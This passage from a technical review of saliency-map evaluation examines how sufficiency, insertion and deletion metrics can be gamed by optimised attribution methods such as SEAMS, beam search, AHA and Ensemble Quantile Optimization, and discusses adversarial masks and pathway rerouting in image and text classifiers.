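*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) presents SEAMS, a method that searches for small sufficient regions. It starts with a uniform mask and adjusts it over hundreds or thousands of steps to keep the model's output close to its output on the full image, while penalizing masks that keep many pixels. It replaces the hidden parts of the image with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image.

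The masks can be very small. In a test of ViT-S/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a set of patches, the average mask budget over ten images was roughly 1.7% of the image. The target probability with a blurred fill was still 0.934.

SEAMS reached an insertion score of 0.822 and a deletion score of 0.257 on ViT-S/16. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, it reached 0.775 and 0.258. These figures have no rivals beside them, since the purpose of that experiment was to compare different outputs that SEAMS can preserve. The comparison with nine other methods uses two different tests:

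- One removes the least relevant pixels first and averages the target probability, so higher is better. SEAMS scored 68.1% on ViT-B/16, against 61.9% for the best rival, and 71.6% on DeiT-III-B/16, against 65.3%.
- The other keeps only the top 10% of the pixels and estimates the rest from their surroundings. SEAMS kept a target probability of 74.2% on ViT-B/16 and 76.3% on DeiT-III-B/16, against 56.4% and 58.9% for the best rival.

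Both tests measure whether the top-ranked pixels are enough. Removing the least relevant pixels first is insertion in reverse, and would give both orders 0.74 in the four-tile example. SEAMS therefore leads on the kind of test that does not penalize a mask for leaving out a second dog. Trędowicz and colleagues also ran tests that remove the most relevant pixels first, and report that even a shortened version of SEAMS beat every rival on all the tests that estimate the missing pixels. This suggests that its masks usually cover what the model needs. But the results are averages over ordinary ImageNet photos, so they do not show how SEAMS performs on images with several copies of an object.

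SEAMS leaves evidence out on those images. Trędowicz and colleagues show fourteen photos of scenes such as a basket of strawberries, a row of monitors and a cluster of apples. DAVE, a method based on how sensitive the output is to each region, highlights all the visible objects. SEAMS concentrates on one or a few, because one is enough to maintain the prediction and the penalty discourages including more.

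They write that this is "not a limitation but a direct consequence of the sufficiency formulation", and that SEAMS correctly identifies that only a fraction of the evidence is necessary. The first claim is fair, since SEAMS does what they designed it to do, but "necessary" is the wrong word. If any strawberry in the basket is enough, the one SEAMS marks is no more necessary than the others, and hiding it would change nothing. They are more careful elsewhere, where they warn readers not to treat the masks as importance maps and say that a region is sufficient only together with the fill used to find it.

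A map can also highlight too few pixels for the test used to evaluate it. On 100 images, the probability with the top 10% of pixels kept was 79.6% after 50 steps of optimisation but only 73.1% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer optimisation makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels, and the evaluator must fill the rest of the 10% with pixels the mask hardly distinguishes.

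Redundancy also complicates the paper's claim that ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny rely on different evidence. Trędowicz and colleagues infer this from the networks' masks, which rarely agree. When SEAMS preserves the class probability, their overlap is 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.6 for repeated runs on the same network. The claim may be true, but both networks might be able to use either region, and the optimiser may simply have found a different one for each. The repeated runs don't exclude this, because they all start from the same uniform mask and differ only in the random distortions. Giving each network the region found for the other would test the claim more directly.

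### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks can be just as confident when shown scattered pixels that mean nothing to people as when shown a recognisable object. They call this overinterpretation.

Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes. They counted a subset of pixels as sufficient if the network's confidence on it stayed above a chosen threshold. To find one, they repeatedly masked whichever pixel reduced confidence least, and kept the pixels that remained longest. With a threshold of 99%, the average subset contained less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels.

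They then kept exactly 5% of every image and measured how often networks trained on full images chose the right class. As a control, they kept a random 5%. They also trained new networks from scratch on the reduced images. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Trained and tested on full images | Trained on full images, tested on selected 5% | Trained on full images, tested on random 5% | Trained and tested on selected 5% | Trained and tested on random 5% |
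|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 9.98 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 10.08 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 10.02 | 92.60 | 53.66 |

The networks were almost as accurate on the selected pixels as on the full images, and their average confidence was 0.012 to 0.035 higher. A map that marked only these pixels would therefore have a better sufficiency score than one that marked the whole image. Four people who tried to classify the same kind of images got 19.2% right, not far above the 10% they would get by guessing.

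Results on ImageNet were similar. Inception v3, an older classifier, needed on average only 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence, and those pixels were often along the image's borders, outside the object. For example, they were on the plate and table for a pizza, and in the sky for a traffic light.

Carter and colleagues argue that these patterns are real signals in the data, because new networks trained on them could classify new images. They also conclude that if a model relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful explanation method should mark them, and a method that favours regions people recognise would mislead its users.

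It is much less certain that the networks relied on those pixels. Two results in the paper point to redundancy. One ResNet18 network classified a subset of pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18 with different random starting weights reached only 25.8% on the same subset. A faster search algorithm also found different pixels on the same CIFAR-10 images, with more of them near the edges, and Carter and colleagues describe both kinds of subset as valid. They also trace a cluster of pixels along the bottom border for ResNet20 to the way their algorithm breaks ties. The choice of pixels therefore depends partly on the search, and a compact map may reflect that search as much as the model.

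The retraining results are weaker support than they look because, as with remove-and-retrain, a new network might learn from the positions of the remaining pixels as well as their values.

*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) raises a more serious objection.

The paper applies a gradient-based version of the same search to vision transformers, using target labels unrelated to the image. The test used four random ImageNet photos and five random labels, including "gibbon", "shovel" and "Australian terrier". For every combination of photo and label, the search found a subset of the photo's pixels that the model classified as that label with over 90% confidence.

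Four photos are a small sample, but they show that pixels can be sufficient for a class without being the ones the model used. A photo that the model does not classify as a shovel can contain pixels that are sufficient for "shovel", and those pixels cannot explain the original prediction. In such cases the search works much like an adversarial attack, except that it hides pixels instead of altering them. The result doesn't show that all of Carter and colleagues' subsets were of this kind, because they searched only for the class that the network had predicted and used different networks.

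Later work has used sufficient subsets more to compare models than to explain single predictions. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) compares the sizes of minimal pixel sets across image models and suggests that size is a good indicator of a model's robustness to unusual images, at least the kind that its own search tool produces. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) associates predictions based on more evidence with higher accuracy. Both results fit Carter and colleagues' earlier finding that sufficient subsets were larger for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones.

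If so, a model that can classify an image from very little of it is not necessarily a good one, and a metric that gives the smallest map the best score may favour maps that highlight the least reliable features the model uses. Carter and colleagues made the subsets larger by averaging several networks or by randomly dropping 20% of the pixels during training and testing. For ResNet20, dropping pixels reduced accuracy on normal images from 92.52% to 91.02% but raised it on corrupted images from 69.44% to 75.46%.

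### What a minimal sufficient set can show

As with ADCC, defenders of compact maps can reply that they are only asking the narrower question of which part of the input is enough to produce the model's prediction. A minimal sufficient set identifies such a part, and anyone can check that it is enough by running the model once.

Finding one small region that is sufficient for a prediction can reveal a serious flaw in a model. Dabkowski and Gal describe a classifier that might recognise polar bears by the snow, because no other class in its data contains snow. If a patch of snow alone produces a confident "polar bear" prediction, the developer has found such a flaw, whether or not the model also uses the bear. A larger saliency map might obscure it.

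But even the narrow answer depends on how the other pixels are filled. The definition in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* sets them all to a baseline value. The answer also depends on what counts as keeping the prediction. The same paper notes that its sets guarantee the original class, but sometimes with very low confidence.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) addresses the second problem by specifying how much of the original confidence an explanation must preserve. If the model was 90% confident in the full image and the required share is 0.9, a sufficient set must reach at least 81%. The paper also identifies "adjustment" pixels, which belong to neither the sufficient nor the necessary explanation but are needed to bring the confidence to its original level. A map that shows only the sufficient set omits these pixels,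 although they affect the output.

The word "minimal" can also mislead, because it means only that removing any pixel from the set loses the prediction. An image may have several minimal sets, some smaller than others. In the four-tile image where either dog is enough, tile A and tile B are each a minimal sufficient set. A map that marks A can show that A is enough for "dog" with a given fill and threshold, but not that the model used only A or that B made no difference to the prediction. Sufficiency alone also does not prove that the model used A on the full image, as the search for "shovel" demonstrates. Running the same search for a few unrelated labels would be a useful control. If it succeeds just as easily for those, the original set is weak evidence about the prediction.

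The defence therefore works for a map with a caption that claims little, but not for a ranking of methods. If an evaluator uses a sufficiency score to decide which map is more faithful, a method can game the score by marking only one strawberry. It can then beat a method that marks them all, even if the model responded to every one.

The difference matters in medicine, where Trędowicz and colleagues also tested SEAMS, using photos of premature infants' retinas. Suppose a photo has two diseased areas, and either would be enough for the model's diagnosis. A map of one area could correctly show enough evidence for the diagnosis, but a doctor who assumed it showed everything the model had found might overlook the other area.

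One remedy is to remove the first sufficient set and search again. In the four-tile image, this finds A and then B. This method can still miss evidence when the sets overlap. If the model needs either A with B or B with C, removing the first pair leaves C without B, and the second search finds nothing because C is not enough alone. The evaluator would have to put A and B back one at a time to discover that the model can also use C.

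## Attribution methods built to maximise the score

SEAMS searches for a small region that keeps the model confident. A designer can use the same kind of search for any perturbation-based metric, looking directly for the map with the best score rather than choosing a rule for importance and then testing the resulting map. Such methods usually beat older ones on the score they target, and researchers disagree about what that shows.

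### Searching for the best words

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) treats sufficiency and comprehensiveness as search problems. Each search selects 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. For sufficiency, it looks for the words that best keep the model's confidence when the rest are hidden. For comprehensiveness, it looks for the words whose removal lowers confidence most. Each search method may run the model about 1,000 times per explanation.

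The simplest search draws random sets of words of the right size, scores them all and keeps the best. Parallel Local Search, which Hase and colleagues recommend, divides the search budget among ten runs. Each run starts from a random set and repeatedly tries a slightly different, untested set, moving to it only if the score improves.

They compared these searches with LIME and other methods on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify text. The table gives the results in percentage points, with the sign of sufficiency set so that higher is better for both scores.

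| Dataset | Sufficiency: LIME | Sufficiency: random search | Sufficiency: local search | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random search | Comprehensiveness: local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −20.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 82.2 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| BoolQ | −2.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 52.0 | 55.8 | 72.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 16.1 | 17.1 | 20.8 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| FEVER | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 37.7 |
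| MultiRC | 5.2 | 7.4 | 10.2 | 39.8 | 35.3 | 40.0 |

Random search beat LIME on sufficiency on all five datasets, although it has no built-in criterion for which words are important. It scored higher because it computed the sufficiency of each candidate attribution and returned the best one.

The comparison also favours the searches because they find a separate set of words for each size and each score, while LIME has to use one ranking of the words for every size and both scores. The searches can therefore return eight different sets for one prediction, and the smaller sets are not necessarily contained in the larger ones. Someone who wants a single account of the prediction would still have to choose among them.

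On Evidence Inference, a dataset about medical trials, the model was on average 20.8 points more confident on the words that local search selected than on the full document. The search probably reached this score partly by leaving out words that counted against the prediction. Those words also affected the model's original confidence, so the selection shows what would make the model most confident better than it shows what produced the prediction.

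### A metric that defines its own explainer

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone uses LIME if an evaluation metric really represents the quality of an explanation. In their terms, an explanation solves a metric for an input if no other explanation of that input scores higher. Any metric that depends only on the input, the explanation and the model's outputs therefore defines its own best explainer, the method that finds a solving explanation for each input.

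For some metrics, an existing method already gets the maximum score. Occlusion hides one word at a time and scores each word by the change in the output. One metric in the literature also hides each word separately, then correlates the change in the output with the word's score. Occlusion gets a correlation of 1 on this metric because its scores are those same changes. A critic can answer that the metric is bad because occlusion overlooks redundant words, such as the adjectives in "This movie is great, superb and beautiful".

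Zhou and Shah therefore turned to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, averaged over every step as words disappear or return one by one. Their objective is the sum of the two (with higher sufficiency better). A sentence of 19 words, the average length in their data, has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to test. But the score depends only on the order of the words and is a sum over steps, so even a partial ranking has a partial score. Beam search uses this:

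1. Try every word in first place and compute the partial scores.
2. Keep the best 100 partial rankings (all of them, if there are fewer).
3. Extend each one with every word it does not yet contain, and again keep the best 100.
4. Repeat until the rankings are complete, then return the best.

For 19 words, this means testing about 16,000 partial rankings. The experiment used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on sentences from film reviews. SHAP, another method in the comparison, divides the prediction among the words using the same game-theoretic rule that ShapleyCAM uses for images.

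| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.218 | −0.212 | 0.006 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | −0.040 | 0.469 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | −0.034 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.682 | −0.033 | 0.649 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | −0.020 | 0.720 |

Beam search had the best results on both scores with a single ranking, which resolves the objection about separate word sets. However, LIME reached 90% of beam search's total, and keeping more than about ten rankings at each step of the search improved the result very little.

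Zhou and Shah expected Goodhart's law to cause three problems. The explanations might do badly on related metrics, exploit the model's weaknesses as an adversarial attack does, or miss the right words in tests where the researchers know the answer. They report that beam search did well on average on several other metrics and was competitive on the tests with known answers, and that they found no strong evidence of exploitation. These checks are the best evidence for optimising a metric, but they come from a case study of one classifier on short sentences.

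### Greedy selection of image regions

A photo has far more pixels than a sentence has words, so image methods first divide the photo into regions. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) divides each photo into 49 patches of similar pixels. Its method, LiMA, then ranks the patches greedily. It tries each remaining patch together with those already chosen, adds the one that raises its objective most, and repeats. It also fills the bottom of the ranking with patches that did badly in the same trials, which reduces the number of evaluations of the objective from 1,225 to 805.

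The objective has four terms:

- Consistency (weight 20) is the similarity between the model's internal representation of the chosen patches and the target class.
- Collaboration (weight 5) is 1 minus the same similarity for the image without those patches.
- Confidence (weight 0.05) is higher when the model's output concentrates on few classes.
- Effectiveness (weight 0.01) favours patches that differ from one another.

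The two large terms measure nearly the same things as insertion and deletion, but use similarity instead of probability. As expected, LiMA does well on both metrics. On ResNet-101, its insertion score was 0.654, against 0.492 for RISE, the best rival apart from LiMA's earlier version. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the corresponding scores were 0.744 and 0.535.

Chen and colleagues also report μFidelity, which measures how well the scores of hidden parts of an image correlate with the fall in the model's output. LiMA does not optimise this metric directly, and its lead mostly disappears. Of the five models tested with μFidelity on ImageNet, LiMA came first on two by small margins and lost on three. On ResNet-101 it scored 0.420, against 0.581 for HSIC-Attribution, a method based on the statistical dependence between visible regions and the output. LiMA came first on both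 face datasets.

Chen and colleagues warn that μFidelity may not capture the quality of a map, because a network's output is not simply a sum of contributions from its inputs. This is fair because a method that looks for good combinations of inputs should not have to produce scores that add up. But if μFidelity is set aside, the large gains on insertion have no independent confirmation on these models.

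In one example from Chen and colleagues, HSIC-Attribution marked the fish in a photo of a clownfish, but the model, LanguageBind, did not respond when the evaluator revealed those regions. LiMA marked the fish and some of the surroundings, and the model recognised the class. Chen and colleagues conclude that human judgement alone is not enough to evaluate attributions. However, the insertion score would be high whether the model needs the background or the search found background that happens to help on a mostly empty canvas.

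### Sampling compact masks

Greedy search can miss regions that help only in combination. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which instead searches for a whole mask of fixed size. In the paper's image classification tests, each mask keeps 8 of 64 regions, so there are about 4.4 billion possible masks. TRACE samples 32 of them, runs the model on each, and selects the seven with the highest target probability. It then makes the regions in those seven more likely to appear in the next sample. After five rounds, it returns the best mask found across all rounds.

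When an evaluator needs a full ranking, the method puts the best part of this mask first and orders the rest by greedy search. The sampling step uses only the target probability on the kept regions, so the deletion metric is a partly independent check.

| Model | Insertion, greedy alone | Insertion, TRACE then greedy | Deletion, greedy alone | Deletion, TRACE then greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-101 version) | 0.668 | 0.685 | 0.046 | 0.072 |
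| ResNet-101 | 0.841 | 0.848 | 0.130 | 0.142 |

Insertion scores improved and deletion scores got worse on both models. The first regions in the new ranking are better at producing the prediction on their own, but removing them affects the prediction less, as one would expect if the image contains redundant evidence. In tests on language models that answer questions about images, deletion scores improved slightly in three of four cases.

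The chosen regions also depend on the size of the mask. Gu and colleagues compared the mask of four regions with the top four from a mask of six, and only 43% of the regions matched. With a mask of 16, the figure fell to 28%. If the model relied on a fixed core of evidence and TRACE found it, larger masks should mostly keep those regions and add others.

TRACE also uses masks to correct a model that wrongly reports an object in a picture. It searches for a mask under which the model answers correctly, and found one in 255 of 270 cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The search and the test both use the right answer as their criterion, so the high rates mainly confirm that the search is effective. Hiding most of a picture may also easily stop a model from reporting an object. Testing random masks of the same size would show how often this happens.

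### Training a network on insertion and deletion

Metric-Driven Attributions (MDA) (Walker, Jha and Ewetz, 2025) directly targets the evaluation metrics. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes it as optimising, separately for each image, the order and size of the changes to a vision transformer's patches. Schinagl and colleagues measured MDA's running time at 13.6 seconds per image. Their own method, AHA, trains a separate network once to produce maps that score well, and then takes 0.016 seconds per image.

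The difficulty is that sorting has no useful gradient. If a region's score rises slightly, the ranking usually stays the same, and then at some point it jumps. AHA replaces the sort with a soft version:

1. The explainer network receives a photo and a class and produces a map.
2. AHA averages the map over the cells of a grid, whose size varies at random between 7 × 7 and 28 × 28.
3. It gives each cell a degree of membership in every rank, based on how close the cell's score is to a target value for that rank. Two cells with nearly equal scores might each belong about half to rank 1 and half to rank 2.
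4. Adding up the memberships in the top k ranks gives a mask in which cells can be partly visible.
5. The classifier, which stays fixed, runs on images masked in this way at 16 steps. The training loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score, plus a small penalty for isolated peaks.

Schinagl and colleagues use grid cells partly because they expect an explainer trained on single pixels to exploit fine artefacts that target the classifier's weaknesses. They also offer a refinement that trains AHA for a few more steps on the test image itself. The table compares the results on ViT-B/16 with those of MDA and of TIS, which removes subsets of a transformer's patches. Both target metrics and the two scores from the Grad-CAM++ paper are averages over three fills.

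| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Average drop (%) | Increase in confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.6381 | 0.1420 | 11.25 | 45.57 |
| MDA | 0.6112 | 0.1556 | 48.67 | 13.27 |
| AHA | 0.6112 | 0.1381 | 15.87 | 36.82 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.6485 | 0.1215 | 12.47 | 42.27 |

Refined AHA leads only on the two scores it optimises, and TIS leads on the other two. This is weak evidence against AHA and MDA, because average drop favours large maps. MDA's lead on insertion depends on the test, which is more telling. With MDA's evaluation code, which uses different fills and 5,000 photos that the model classifies confidently, MDA beats TIS by 0.856 to 0.761. On the full set of 50,000 photos, with the three fills, it loses by 0.611 to 0.638. All these figures come from a competitor, but the same competitor ran both tests.

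Schinagl and colleagues ran further checks to show that AHA's results are not artefacts of its objective. On ROAD, which fills removed regions with values estimated from their surroundings, AHA scored 0.555, TIS 0.543 and MDA 0.498. On MAS, which uses the values in a map as well as their order, MDA beat AHA by 0.497 to 0.471. Both metrics still remove or restore ranked pixels and measure the change in the output, so they closely resemble the training objective. Schinagl and colleagues also compared the maps with outlines of the objects, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. On this check, AHA came close to MDA and beat TIS.

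Their most useful check has a known answer. They trained a classifier further on photos in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it correctly classified every sunglasses photo with the circle. They had trained the AHA explainer on the original classifier, without any photos containing the circle. Its first map marked ordinary features of the class, but the map moved towards the circle over up to five refinement steps on the altered classifier.

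The result supports refinement, though it covers only one shortcut in one class. It also exposes a weakness of the fast version, which skips refinement and never runs the classifier. The explainer only predicts which map would have scored well on the classifier it was trained with, so it would produce the same map for any model that predicted the same class.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) train an explainer that also produces maps without access to the model. They collect maps from several existing methods, remove duplicates and filter the rest for quality, then reward the network for matching the patterns in these maps and for what they call local correlation. They report the highest overall faithfulness across ten metrics on 12 tasks. If the filter keeps the maps with the best faithfulness scores, the metrics have shaped the training data, and the ten scores are less independent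 of the training.

The table lists what each method optimises and whether it also faced a test outside its objective.

| Method | Quantity optimised | Main quantities reported | Independent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Local Search | Sufficiency or comprehensiveness | The same two | None in the main comparison |
| Beam search | Sum of the two | The same two and their sum | Other metrics and known answers, mostly favourable |
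| LiMA | Mainly similarity to the class, with regions kept and removed | Insertion, deletion | μFidelity, mixed |
| TRACE | Target probability on a fixed number of regions | Insertion, repaired answers | Deletion, worse on two classifiers and mostly better on language models |
| MDA | The evaluation metrics | Insertion, deletion | Average drop, poor; object outlines, good |
| AHA | Soft insertion and deletion | Insertion, deletion | Average drop, behind TIS; white circle, found after refinement |
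| DeepFaith | Match to filtered maps, local correlation | Ten faithfulness metrics | Depends on the filter |

### What a win on the target score proves

Zhou and Shah make a good case for optimising the score. Anyone who ranks methods by a score has accepted that a higher score means a better explanation, and cannot reject the highest-scoring explanation just because someone searched for it. Designers of older methods presumably did a slower form of the same search by trying several versions and keeping the ones that scored well.

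The objection is that testing a method on its own objective is circular, because the test measures only how similar the method and the metric are. Zhou and Shah also support this objection, pointing out that for any explainer we can construct a metric that it wins, such as closeness to the explainer's own output. Fake-CAM, for example, would score perfectly on a metric that measures closeness to Fake-CAM. Winning therefore shows that the optimiser works, but not whether the metric was worth optimising.

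*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested its method, designed for language models, on a vision transformer by ranking the patches of a photo of a dog and a cat. The ranking did well on a sufficiency curve, but the paper says that the method had optimised this curve, so the result "merely validates" that the algorithm transfers to vision transformers.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A metric can be a reasonable guide to faithfulness when maps were not chosen for their scores, but a poor one when the highest-scoring map is selected from thousands of candidates. If a few strange masked inputs make the model confident for the wrong reasons, an optimiser will tend to find them, while LIME has no particular tendency to do so. Experiments can test whether a higher score still means a more faithful map after heavy optimisation.

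One way to test whether an optimiser is exploiting a metric is to track an independent score, based on different assumptions, while the optimisation runs. Both scores should rise together if the metric remains a good guide, but the independent score should level off or fall if the optimiser is exploiting it. AHA passes a small version of this test, since three refinement steps improved its average drop and increase in confidence scores along with insertion and deletion. Adding TRACE to greedy search fails the test on the two classifiers above, where insertion rose but deletion got worse. *Does Explainability Transfer? (2026)*, a benchmark of attribution methods on eight image networks, found no method that was best in every respect and advises against evaluating methods with a single metric.

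Models with planted evidence, like the white circle, are a stronger test because the researcher knows what the map should show. If an optimised map found the planted evidence more often than LIME or Grad-CAM across many kinds of shortcut, its advantage would be hard to dismiss as circular. A map that scored higher but found the evidence less often would show that a higher score does not mean a better explanation. Researchers can also check whether the network reaches its answer through the same internal features, as Zhang and McMillan did for their own optimiser, Ensemble Quantile Optimization.

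Zhou and Shah prefer to judge explanations by whether they demonstrably help in practical tasks. This avoids the circularity, but an explanation can help people without describing the model, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation shows. On present evidence, optimisation looks safer for short texts, where beam search passed several outside checks, than for images, where the results of such checks are mixed.

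### Training the model on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues propose changing the model so that optimising the score becomes less risky. They argue that the model's output on a strange input depends on things that people do not expect an explanation to reflect. This differs from the usual complaint that nobody can tell whether missing evidence or strange input caused a fall in confidence. They see no such doubt for a single trained model, because the evaluator replaced some words and the output changed.

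One published example is a model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, the evaluator replaces the word with a mask symbol and compares the outputs. The symbol wasn't in the model's sentiment training data, so the model's output for it comes from its earlier training, its random starting weights and its settings. Every explanation of this model would partly reflect those three factors.

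Their remedy adds a masked copy of each text to the training data, with the same label. The copy keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. This trains the model on the kind of masked text that the evaluator uses. Unlike in remove-and-retrain, the explanations describe the model that people will use, and each prediction gets its own score.

Masked training lowered accuracy on normal texts by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and raised accuracy on texts with randomly removed words by up to 22.9 points. Before masked training, accuracy on the same texts could differ by more than 10 points depending on how the evaluator removed the words. Masked training almost eliminated these differences.

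The explanation scores often got worse. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness random search could reach fell from 55.8 to 31.6, and on SNLI its sufficiency fell from 1.5 to −15.4. Hase and colleagues explain that words that push confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the masked texts are unfamiliar to the model. If so, a good part of the original scores came from that unfamiliarity. Comprehensiveness may also have fallen because a model trained on 5% of the words has learned to use whatever evidence remains, so removing the most important words should lower its confidence less.

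Hase and colleagues go too far when they conclude that we should be comfortable optimising the two scores with such a model. Masked training makes random selections familiar to the model, but a search tests up to a thousand selections and returns the best-scoring one, which may still be unfamiliar. Masked training also doesn't stop a search for sufficiency from leaving out redundant features. It only helps people who can retrain the model, because an explanation of the retrained version may not hold for the original.

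They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee masked training removes the influence of the random starting weights. A direct test would be to train several models that differ only in those weights and compare their explanations of the same texts. If masked training works as intended, the explanations should agree more closely than they do without it.

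## Optimising the insertion curve and looking inside the network

Hiding part of a photo can create shapes that the network responds to, like the oval that looked like a balloon. An optimiser that controls thousands of pixels separately can exploit this by turning the mask into an adversarial pattern, which fools the network without adding real evidence.

Researchers have known about this since at least 2017 and have mostly dealt with it by restricting the masks. Zhang and McMillan removed the restrictions, optimised the insertion score directly, and then examined the network's internal activity to find out how the resulting maps scored so well.

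### Masks that create patterns

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the smallest region whose removal makes a classifier lose confidence. When they let the search set each pixel freely, it often produced patterns instead of removing the object. In one photo, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it left a pole in place and drew sharp shapes in the sky. Both masks stopped GoogLeNet, an older classifier, from recognising the image. They note that such patterns are easier to create with plain colours and noise than with blur.

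They accept that these patterns reveal something about the network, but they wanted to explain its behaviour on ordinary images. They therefore added three guards:

- The search sets the values of a coarse 28 × 28 grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.
- A penalty on differences between neighbouring values keeps the mask smooth.
- Small random shifts of the mask during the search spoil any pattern that works only in one exact position.

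This approach balances the mask's effect, size and smoothness in a single formula. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that the three quantities have no common unit, so the mask depends on arbitrary weights. Their method fixes the area, for instance at 5% of the image, and searches only among masks with a guaranteed level of smoothness. It repeats the search for larger areas and takes the smallest area whose class score reaches that of the full image. On a photo of a porcupine, about 15% of the image scored higher than the full image.

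Smooth masks cannot show fine detail, such as the wires of a fence or small lesions in a retina. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) therefore drops the smoothness constraint and restricts the network's response to the mask instead. Its method, FGVis, treats each unit in the network as a detector of some feature at some position. If a unit's activation on the original image is a non-negative value h, its activation on the masked image should stay between 0 and h. The masked image can then lose features but not gain new ones. FGVis enforces these bounds during the search by discarding the gradient through any unit that violates them.

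To test the filter, they took 1,000 ImageNet photos and searched for a mask that would make the network choose the class it had given the lowest probability. Without the filter, the search succeeded on every photo with all four networks. In one case, a masked photo of an agama, a kind of lizard, was classified as a limousine with a probability of 1. With the filter, the search succeeded on 0.2% of the photos for VGG-16 and on none for the other three networks.

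FGVis also had much better deletion scores than RISE (0.064 against 0.108 on ResNet-50). Wagner and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine detail of its explanations. *HyenaPixel* (2024) repeats the warning about adversarial masks and applies the FGVis filter to newer networks, including transformers.

### Ensemble Quantile Optimization

Earlier optimisers approximated the insertion score, typically by optimising one mask of one size and adding rules about smoothness. If such a method produced a poor map, nobody could tell whether the metric or the approximation was at fault. Zhang and McMillan designed Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) to optimise the whole insertion curve, so that its maps would show what the metric rewards.

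EQO works on one image at a time and leaves the network unchanged:

1. It starts with a mask that keeps about 10% of the image. Each pixel has a value α between 0 (fully replaced by the fill) and 1 (fully visible).
2. It adjusts these values over 100 steps to raise the network's score for the class it predicted on the full image.
3. It repeats this for masks that keep 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the image. Each mask can add to the previous one but not take anything away, so the masks are nested, like the images in an insertion test.
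4. It averages the five masks to produce the saliency map.

For a mask that should keep a share a of the N pixels, the search minimises

loss = −s + β × |sum of all α − a × N|

where s is the class score on the masked image. The second term penalises masks that keep too much or too little, and β, which sets the strength of this penalty, is 0.1. The search uses the raw class score, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, whereas the insertion test uses the probability.

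A pixel that is fully visible in all five masks gets an average of 1. One that first appears in the 50% mask is visible in three of the five and gets 0.6. Partly visible pixels get values in between, which helps turn five masks into a full ranking.

The table compares EQO with three other methods on ImageNet.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 |
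|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.480 | 0.125 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.473 | 0.130 | 0.516 | 0.149 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.849 | 0.207 |

EQO had by far the highest insertion scores of all the methods tested, including eight that are not in the table. It also had the worst deletion scores on both networks, a warning sign that an evaluator can see without looking inside the network. An evaluator who looked only at the insertion score minus the deletion score would miss this sign, because EQO still beats Grad-CAM on that measure, by 0.642 to 0.424 on ResNet-50.

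The maps also look like noise. Across 100 maps, the top 20% of pixels were so scattered that the largest connected patch held only 2.4% of them on average.

### Pathway rerouting

Zhang and McMillan argue that EQO's masked images recover the prediction through internal features that did not support it on the original image. They call this pathway rerouting.

Suppose a network can recognise a dog by its muzzle or by the texture of its fur. On the original photo, the muzzle detector responds strongly and the fur detector weakly. A speckled mask might break up the muzzle but create a texture that makes the fur detector respond very strongly. The probability of "dog" would stay high and the map would get an excellent insertion score. However, the map would mark the pixels that best trigger the fur detector, which contributed little to the original prediction.

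#### Removing the original channels

The most direct of the paper's three checks removes the features behind the original prediction and repeats the insertion test. The check works on channels, each of which holds one feature detector's responses across the whole image. The last feature layer has 512 channels in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50.

For each original image, the researchers set to zero whichever channel lowered the class probability most, then the next, and so on until the probability had fallen by at least half. They then kept the same channels at zero during an insertion test of every method and computed

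ratio = insertion score with these channels removed / normal insertion score

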